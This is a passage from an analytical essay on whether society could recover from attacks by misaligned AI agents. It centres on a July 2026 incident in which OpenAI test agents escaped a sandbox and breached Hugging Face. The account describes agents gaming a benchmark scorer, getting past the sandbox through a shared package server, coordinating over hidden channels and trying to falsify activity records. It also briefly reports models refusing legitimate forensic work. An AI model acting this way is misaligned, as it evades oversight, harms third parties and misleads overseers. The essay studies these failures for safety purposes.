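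That condition limits what the study can show about AI failures in general. Researchers had already described all ten failures and built tests for them, and without a test the agents have nothing to improve. When the agents worked against only one test, the repair did not carry over to others. Such a system would not by itself have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may lack tests, including failures that were too minor in weak models for anyone to study. Some faults may show up only after days of independent work, which slows each attempt at repair. The study also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training, so it leaves open one of the conditions in Majumdar and Chavan's model.

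### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Developers can repair only the failures they know about, and many AI companies make flaws difficult to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply the models themselves, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent had no channel.

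The policies that do cover AI mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. For *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, three accepted reports and eight refused them. Only one accepted reports of *hallucinations*, or invented facts, and six refused them. Some of the reasons given relate to the difficulty of fixing these flaws. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", OpenAI wrote that some issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded problems that people can't reproduce consistently. Refusing a reward for an unfixable flaw is understandable, but a company that also provides no other way to report it may not learn how often the flaw causes harm. A few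 companies, including Google, avoid this by providing a separate channel for such reports.

CERT/CC and the CVE list rely on assumptions that often don't hold for AI. A CVE number refers to a flaw in a particular product, and an owner can look up which versions have it and whether a patch exists. But an injection technique may work on a dozen companies' models, at a different rate on each, and may stop working or start again after an unannounced update. Sinha and colleagues propose recording each type of attack separately from its individual cases in particular systems. Software security already does this, with one list for types of weakness and the CVE list for individual flaws.

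Disclosure deadlines are also harder to justify for AI flaws. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline put pressure on makers who could write a patch but had not. If nobody knows how to write one, publication warns users but also teaches attackers a method that will keep working. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect AI flaws to need longer deadlines and coordination among more parties. Some researchers want new, separate centres for this. Sinha and colleagues would instead extend the existing institutions, because attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest, whether that is the model or the software around it.

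The organisers of the injection competition improvised something close to coordinated disclosure. They gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all on one openly available model, and none of these had worked on a closed model. However, this process depended on arrangements between the organisers and the developers who took part. A customer who finds that a shop's AI assistant follows instructions in product descriptions written by strangers may have no one to tell except the shop, which probably bought the model from another company and can't retrain it.

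## What happened when misaligned AI agents broke into a live network?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was both a product failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. Both companies then published accounts that give dates and often times of day, so we can measure how long each stage of the correction took.

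### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark from a research group led from the University of California, Berkeley. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* explains that the benchmark gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must produce a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It ran both without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no direct connection to the internet. They could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

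Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another through Artifactory. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

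Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The two companies and the researchers agree that the agents wanted a passing score. The companies had said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

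### The warnings

The agents' behaviour had been visible for weeks. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

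The intrusion continued for another week, until Artifactory failed late on 4 July because of the agents' heavy use. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that intruders had taken over the server. The responders shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although the responders had seen them on 27 June.

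### A repair that lasted 47 hours

OpenAI then did most of what a good software company does after a break-in. Over 5 and 6 July it rebuilt Artifactory, removed the password all the agents had shared, blocked the flawed functions and limited what agents could ask the server to do. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. At first the repair seemed to work, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

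The rebuilt server had come online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through it again. The repair had held for 46 hours and 50 minutes, or much less if we count only the time after testing resumed.

The iterative view relies on repairs that last long enough to be useful. OpenAI's report describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that the agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. If one product has that many flaws and an attacker can find them that quickly, fixing one helps the defender very little.

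OpenAI's repair of the server also fixed only part of the problem, because the agents that got out on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the messages and the internet access were available. Its later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings, and that such behaviour became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. As with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, this fault was in the model's weights, so changing Artifactory could not fix it.

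The bypass does not prove that agents like these can get round any repair. Horatau, a security engineer, thinks the sandbox was badly designed from the start, because every agent could reach a shared service that was connected to the network. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that engineers have had trouble with sandboxes for over 30 years and now build them on the assumption that somebody will eventually break out. OpenAI could have removed the shared service on 5 July but did so only after 20 July, once the damage was done. Its first repair fixed a flaw without changing the design, which is usual in software and normally sensible.

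### Breach, detection and attribution

Once they were on the internet, the agents found passwords and access tokens that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally made public. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one of the company's servers returned confidential settings to them, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands on it. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator control of several groups of servers.

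Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last action that the company's investigators recovered to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after staff had cut off the agents' network access. Together, these statements put the response on that Monday, about two days after the breach began. An automatic system had connected the signs earlier, but it did not mark its alert as critical, so nobody on call was paged immediately. Hugging Face admits that it lost valuable time as a result. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

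Hugging Face knew by then that an AI system had attacked it, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose system it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, in response to a different attack. Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own research systems, in some cases using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because its intruder had used them. That is how OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own agents.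 OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July in a statement that credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI, but it relied on what Hugging Face had already found to link the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

| Event | Time since the breach of Hugging Face began |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours, at most |
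| Hugging Face announces the intrusion, 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents as the intruder, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |

OpenAI informed the public within about a day of finding out about the breach, and nearly all of the delay came before it knew. The breach began 14 days after the alert of 27 June, and 11 and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July. A victim can remove intruding agents from its own network, but only the company that runs them can switch them off. OpenAI continued running tests of the same kind for six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

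### The case for the iterative view

The harm was small for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, but the only customer content they read was five datasets related to the tests. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the weaknesses as familiar and says a capable human attacker could also have found and exploited them. Ordinary precautions stopped the agents in several places. For example, the main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and two attempts to enter it failed.

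The usual incident response also worked. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. JFrog fixed the flaw that had let the agents out. Both companies published what had gone wrong in enough detail for others to check their own systems.

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the agents' actions in hours instead of days. There were about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's models had first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face had to switch to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

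OpenAI also argues that the test conditions were unusual. In experiments after the incident, its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it ran them with the instructions and software that customers get. This result is more reassuring about ChatGPT's users than about research, where companies try out their most capable models first and sometimes have to remove the safeguards to measure them. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when thousands of agents share what they find, because even if it had cut the 700 attackers to seven, one of them could still have got in.

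### The case against it

In May and again in June, people at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing, but the tests continued. Two weeks before the breach, the staff on call had information that could have led to a correction, but they judged that no action was needed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The harm also stayed small partly because the agents weren't trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face who helped write its technical account, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Each time it sent the cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The Morris worm was mild partly for a similar reason. With the same administrator control of several groups of servers, agents trying to do damage could have done a great deal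 in two days.

The agents were misaligned in the sense used here, because they pursued a score by means that OpenAI had not intended and did not want. Some experts doubt that they were misaligned in any interesting sense. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American. He called the behaviour cheating, which describes the motive well. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack although they recognised in their written reasoning that it lay outside their tasks. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read.

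The agents also sought some lasting control as a means to a passing score, which required them to stay connected. They set up programs on Hugging Face's servers that would come back after somebody deleted them, and they found new routes when old ones closed. The next section considers whether agents with larger aims would go further.

Hugging Face's success may not be typical either, because victims cannot be relied on to notice every intrusion. After the incident, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that these models did not strictly escape, because somebody had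 given them internet access by mistake. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

### Who investigates?

Most of what is known about the warnings and delays comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is portrayed. Hugging Face's records confirm the events on its own network. When Hugging Face published the records in late July, noze noted that no outside expert had yet confirmed the forensic findings.

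The investigation by Wijk and colleagues partly filled the gap. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. It could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They call the arrangement an excellent precedent for third-party investigation of such incidents.

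The investigators' remit covered how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. Someone judging the iterative view would most want those parts checked. The investigators also acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who did not need a company's invitation would face less of this pressure.

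Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime statute, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out of control. One of his readers answers that prosecutors proved Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the statute was not written to cover. Schneier adds that the intrusion would have been an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

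OpenAI promises in its safety policy to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until suitable safeguards are specified. Fortune (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the agents may already have passed that level. But the policy is voluntary in the United States, so OpenAI decides whether it has complied. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August.

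### What OpenAI changed

In the first days after identifying the agents, OpenAI blocked the benchmark, removed Artifactory from the research environment and cut that environment off from most of the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model. It set out much broader changes in its August report. Risky tests now have two independent layers of network isolation, so agents should no longer be able to get out through a single unknown flaw. OpenAI is also extending a system in which AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing.

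The most useful change may be that staff on call are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Without this rule, the run on 27 June continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

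In August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. TechSpot reported that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI suspended research in which its strongest models could run code or use the internet, and later resumed some of it under tighter controls.

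Another escape followed on 20 September. An agent whose task was to look up information tried to reach a search engine directly and failed, then found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot outside the sandbox. 北京商报 reports that the training was already penalising this kind of escape. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers heard of it within another three. The kill switch failed to stop the agent, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI judged the episode less serious than the earlier ones. It closed the gap in two separate layers and permanently ended the training run. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said training would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

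On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without permission.

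### Learning or repetition?

Detection clearly improved. The time between outside access and an alert fell from 11 and a half days in July to 15 minutes in September. The second agent is not known to have broken into anything, though this may be partly due to its task, since an agent told to look up information has less reason to attack a company than one told to write exploits. One fast alert is a small sample, but the monitors caught a new kind of escape in a different training run, which is a better test than replaying July's records.

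Prevention improved much less. In May, July and September, agents got onto the internet through gaps that OpenAI had not foreseen, and each time the company closed the gap afterwards. The penalty in training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary software follows the same pattern, where people get better at responding while new flaws keep turning up. This is tolerable as long as an agent can do little harm in a quarter of an hour on the internet.

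Parts of OpenAI's August plan are meant to break the pattern. The plan bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, with an exception for a service that supplies stored copies of internet material. OpenAI was also working towards having its own models continually attack its research systems, to find weaknesses before the agents under test did. It was building tools to halt a particular kind of test across the company. In Wildavsky's terms, these measures add anticipation to resilience. The September escape came 25 days after OpenAI published the plan, so the new restrictions either did not yet cover that training run or had a gap.

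Tools for halting tests would not have helped in June, because nobody ordered a halt. The ban on internet access is potentially stronger because it could prevent a whole class of escapes, much as a memory-safe language prevents a class of flaws. But the July sandbox also had no direct internet access, and the agents escaped through a service that OpenAI ran. The service that supplies stored copies of web pages can also fetch live pages for other research work if OpenAI approves. The ban will improve on the old sandbox only if nothing the models can reach, including this service, can relay a message to the internet.

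## Would these defences hold against a capable misaligned agent?

Hugging Face's staff noticed the break-in of July 2026 about two days late, but they still had time to act and working systems to act with. Muddling through depends on both. People can recover from an attack if

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>respond</sub> < *t*<sub>loss</sub>

and if the means of correction survive until the response is complete. Here *t*<sub>detect</sub> is the time from the start of the attack until somebody notices it, *t*<sub>respond</sub> is the further time it takes to stop the attacker, and *t*<sub>loss</sub> is the time the attacker needs, counted from the start, to cause an irrecoverable loss.

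Suppose an intruder gets into the online shop and needs 30 hours to find and erase every copy of the shop's records. The monitoring raises an alarm after 6 hours, and the programmer takes another 4 to lock the intruder out. The shop keeps its records because the intruder had only 10 of the 30 hours it needed.

Suppose the shop now has better monitoring, which raises the alarm after 1 hour. Detection and repair should then take 5 hours in all. But this intruder spent the first half-hour changing the administrators' passwords, so the programmer has to drive to the data centre and regain control of each machine by hand, which takes 40 hours. The total is 41 hours, and the records are gone after 30. The shop loses them despite noticing the attack six times sooner than before, because the intruder first attacked its means of correcting the problem.

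A shop can lose its records permanently with almost no effect on society. For society, *t*<sub>loss</sub> is the time until nobody anywhere can repair the damage, and no human attacker has come close to that point. Society has therefore met the condition by a huge margin, even though individual victims failed it badly. The pessimists claim that a capable misaligned agent could use up that margin.

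### A repair that destroyed the means of repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* centres on failures that nobody could correct. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) His first example is Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could go there to fix it, so the engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, its battery was wearing out, and they sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact.

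Yudkowsky concludes that a channel for sending patches to an inaccessible machine helps but doesn't make the machine accessible, just as wings hold an aeroplane up without removing its weight. If a fault breaks the channel, engineers can no longer use it to repair the machine. In internet security, there has usually been another way to repair machines. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 left computers unable to start and download the corrected version, but technicians could go to them and delete the bad file by hand.

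He adds two more cases. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. In 1940 French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans were faster, and France fell. A commenter reads all three cases as failures of control, which is close to the recovery condition, since nobody detected the leak on Mars Observer, France responded too slowly, and Viking 1's operators lost the means to correct it.

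Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky treats superintelligence differently from an approaching asteroid because evidence gathered beforehand would be of so little use. He rejected this and compared war with policing. If a city's police fail to stop a crime, they can try again the next day, but if a country's defences fail, "the country falls and you don't get to try again".

The Morris worm, NotPetya and the Binance theft all got past internet defences, but each time the defenders could still repair the damage afterwards and prepare for the next attack. Their experience is good evidence about attackers who leave the defenders in place, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who would use a first success to stop the defenders from trying again, because no attacker on record has tried to do that to society as a whole.

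However, we can't infer how likely a failure is from the fact that it would be final. One reader points out that Germany also had only one try at the Ardennes, and its plan worked. A misaligned agent may also get only one try, because its developers can shut it down if it fails to take control. Another reader adds that the weaker player has a better chance of winning a single contest than a best-of-five. A one-off struggle could therefore help whichever side is weaker.

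### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith accept that a critical try may come, but expect people to have a lot of relevant experience by then. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's essay quote Carlsmith as saying that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures".

One participant there gives quite a strong version of the shared view. If a dangerous kind of misalignment appears only late, in very capable systems, people will already have had well-behaved systems of nearly the same ability for some time, and can use them to work on the problem. If it appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. The participant admits that what researchers learn from weaker systems might not hold for stronger ones.

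A researcher whose older remarks came up in the same discussion says such preparation could include experimenting on weaker systems, making the rest of the world harder to attack, and using AI to do as much alignment research as possible. The researcher thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that a forecast will be substantially worse if it ignores the preparation. Preparation can help meet the recovery condition by shortening detection and response and lengthening the time an attacker needs. OpenAI had already cut detection time from days to minutes by September 2026.

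Yudkowsky replies that people will learn something from tests, but probably not enough. NASA lost Mars Observer even though it had flown earlier probes, tested its equipment in vacuum chambers and understood the physics almost perfectly. AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their models. He also thinks the tests are misleading, because an experiment that people are sure to survive has to use an AI system that could not kill them, and a system that reasons well will know this. He compares it to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a clever thief would pay back the ten.

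A commenter who takes part in wargames at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI is harder to test than almost anything else engineers build. Unlike a rocket or a car, an AI system may try to work out whether it is being tested, and may behave differently once it decides that it isn't. Another commenter objects to relying on gradual progress alone. If physicists feared that a large nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, exploding one a tenth of the size would not reassure them much unless they knew why the small test was informative about the large one.

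The evidence on whether lessons carry over is mixed. Chen and colleagues' agents found training methods on small models that still worked on models nearly five times as large, which supports Christiano's view. But an agent escaped in September even though OpenAI was already penalising escapes in training. So far, lessons about monitoring AI systems seem to have carried over better than lessons about changing their behaviour. Nobody has tested either kind of lesson on a system that could gain a great deal by deceiving its testers.

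Several readers thought that the disagreement was about quantities and that the essay did not settle them. The wargames commenter offers some rough numbers. If people face one critical try with a one in three chance of failure, they will probably get through. With two independent tries of that kind, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (2/3)<sup>2</sup> = 5/9,

or about 56 per cent. This commenter expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and guesses that the chance of failure is 80 or 90 per cent if companies keep racing each other. These are personal estimates, and they depend heavily on how independent the tries are. The same commenter also describes how to avoid critical tries. Realistic rehearsals make an attempt less of a first try, and layers of monitoring and redundancy make it less critical. A security engineer would recommend much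 the same.

### Defences spread across society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a single decisive contest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control without drastic measures. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. New AI methods may arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, because organisations have to build products, test them and change how people work. They expect the slowest progress where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, spent more than twenty years moving to gradually more realistic conditions. If that pattern holds, AI systems will not run much that is vital until people have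 long experience with them.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to attacks, with the internet as their precedent. They recall that 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping sites. Society coped by paying for bug reports, improving browsers and operating systems, testing code automatically and patching better, without restricting access to computers. Automatic tools for finding flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and anybody could download them. Defenders benefited most, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands, which relies on a single chokepoint and fails once somebody gets past it. Resilience also works at later stages of an attack. Somebody planning to spread a disease still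 needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can block the attack at those points whoever did the planning.

This is the best case for the optimistic reading of the internet's history, but its proponents concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything, that AI may again upset the balance between attack and defence, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Their essay on resilience is about people who misuse AI. Slow adoption gives less protection against an agent that breaks in, because it can enter the network of a hospital that has bought no AI. In their precedent, worms caused havoc for about five years before the defences caught up.

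### The test network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how quickly current models can take over a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which used a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine attached to the network, were given no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems without human help.

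According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in OpenAI's July tests, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

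AISI's test left out most of what could have stopped the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats from AISI's technical report. The computers ran automatic protection software, but the network had no security team, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A setup error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer servers they were meant to break into first. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. The network was small and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

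So the test measures how long an attacker needs when nobody is trying to detect it. It doesn't show that these models would succeed against a staffed network, and administrator control is still some way from an irrecoverable loss. But it suggests that defenders of a similar network would have about 15 hours to notice the intruder and remove it. Hugging Face took up to 58 hours. Having a security team doesn't guarantee that an intrusion will be caught, either. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that US government testers broke deep into two infrastructure organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

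*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model solved all of the company's exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In exercises on evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, against 51 for the older model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If models are improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in, defenders who monitor their networks have gained a relative advantage, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

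Criminals' use of AI has lagged behind what the models can do. In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

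### Which of the old limits would remain

Online, an agent hardly needs accomplices, because it can run as many copies of itself as it can find computing power for, and it doesn't have to pay them. But the copies won't necessarily cooperate or keep its plans secret. In July, hundreds of agents in the same group did not join the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff could read the agents' messages. In the physical world, an agent still needs people or robots to act for it. It might hire people who don't know whom they are working for, as thieves already do with money mules.

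Attackers' mistakes protect defenders less than they used to. Most of what the agents tried at Hugging Face achieved nothing. A human burglar who failed that often would give up or end up in prison, whereas an agent loses almost nothing by trying again. But every failed attempt can leave a trace, so attackers' mistakes still help defenders wherever somebody reads the logs quickly.

The profit motive would do little to restrain a misaligned agent. The attacks that Florêncio and Herley found unprofitable may suit an attacker that doesn't want money, and the agents in July were trying to get a passing score. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. That is plausible for people who use AI, but it leaves out agents with their own goals. AI also makes poorer victims profitable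 for ordinary thieves. If a break-in used to take $50,000 of expert labour (an invented figure) and now costs $168, a thief can profit from victims about 300 times poorer.

Fear of punishment doesn't apply directly to an agent, since nobody can imprison it. Its developers can shut it down or retrain it, but an agent that foresees this has reason to hide as well as to behave. The wargames commenter would also "pay our AIs" so that they do better by cooperating. The law can still punish the developers, who decide how carefully to train and monitor their systems. An agent in a data centre has one practical reason for restraint that resembles a state's. It depends on people to keep the electricity on and replace broken chips, so it would harm itself by ruining the society that supplies its power and hardware. This reason would weaken as machines took over the work.

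Deliberate delays hold up better. A bank that holds a large transfer until the next day adds those hours to *t*<sub>loss</sub>, whoever the attacker is. The delay helps only if someone checks the transfer in the meantime.

Physical fallback is probably the most robust defence. An intruder inside a network can't stop an engineer from closing a switch by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. But it works only while companies keep their manual controls, and it would do little against an agent that could direct robots or persuade the engineers to stay at home.

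### A weakness under many systems at once

Defences spread across society help only if they fail independently, and many of them rely on the same cryptography. Browsers use it to check that a shop's website is genuine, and computers use it to check that a patch comes from the software's maker before installing it. If one widely used method fails, every system that relies on it becomes weaker at the same time, however different those systems are otherwise.

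On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and kept their methods secret.

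Outsiders can't judge how serious this is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't name the affected methods. Three days earlier, three US agencies had said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, warned of "a significant threat" in a separate notice. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their messages. If the weaknesses affected the signatures on patches, which nobody has said they do, an attacker could use the system that delivers repairs to spread false patches, which computers would accept as genuine.

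NIST, the US standards agency, has already approved replacements called *post-quantum* methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and the companies say the new findings do not affect them. Both companies had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Society's recovery now depends on whether enough systems can switch before somebody hostile finds the same weaknesses. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Even a completed switch won't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and may later be able to read.

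In July the cryptographer Matthew Green called this the best possible time for AI to become good at codebreaking (quoted in Willison, 2026), because the world was already replacing its old cryptographic methods and attacks by AI would show which new ones deserved trust. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had just reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist attacks by quantum computers. The failure taught people something and affected no production system, which makes it the kind of early, survivable failure that Christiano and Carlsmith are counting on.

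The December findings give reasons both to expect these defences to hold and to doubt it. People found and reported the weaknesses and began repairs before any known attack, which is how anticipation should work. But human experts had missed these weaknesses, and researchers found them only because they were directing the models and reading the results. If a misaligned agent found such a weakness on its own and kept it secret, defenders would only begin to learn of it when the agent used it.

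### AI on the defenders' side

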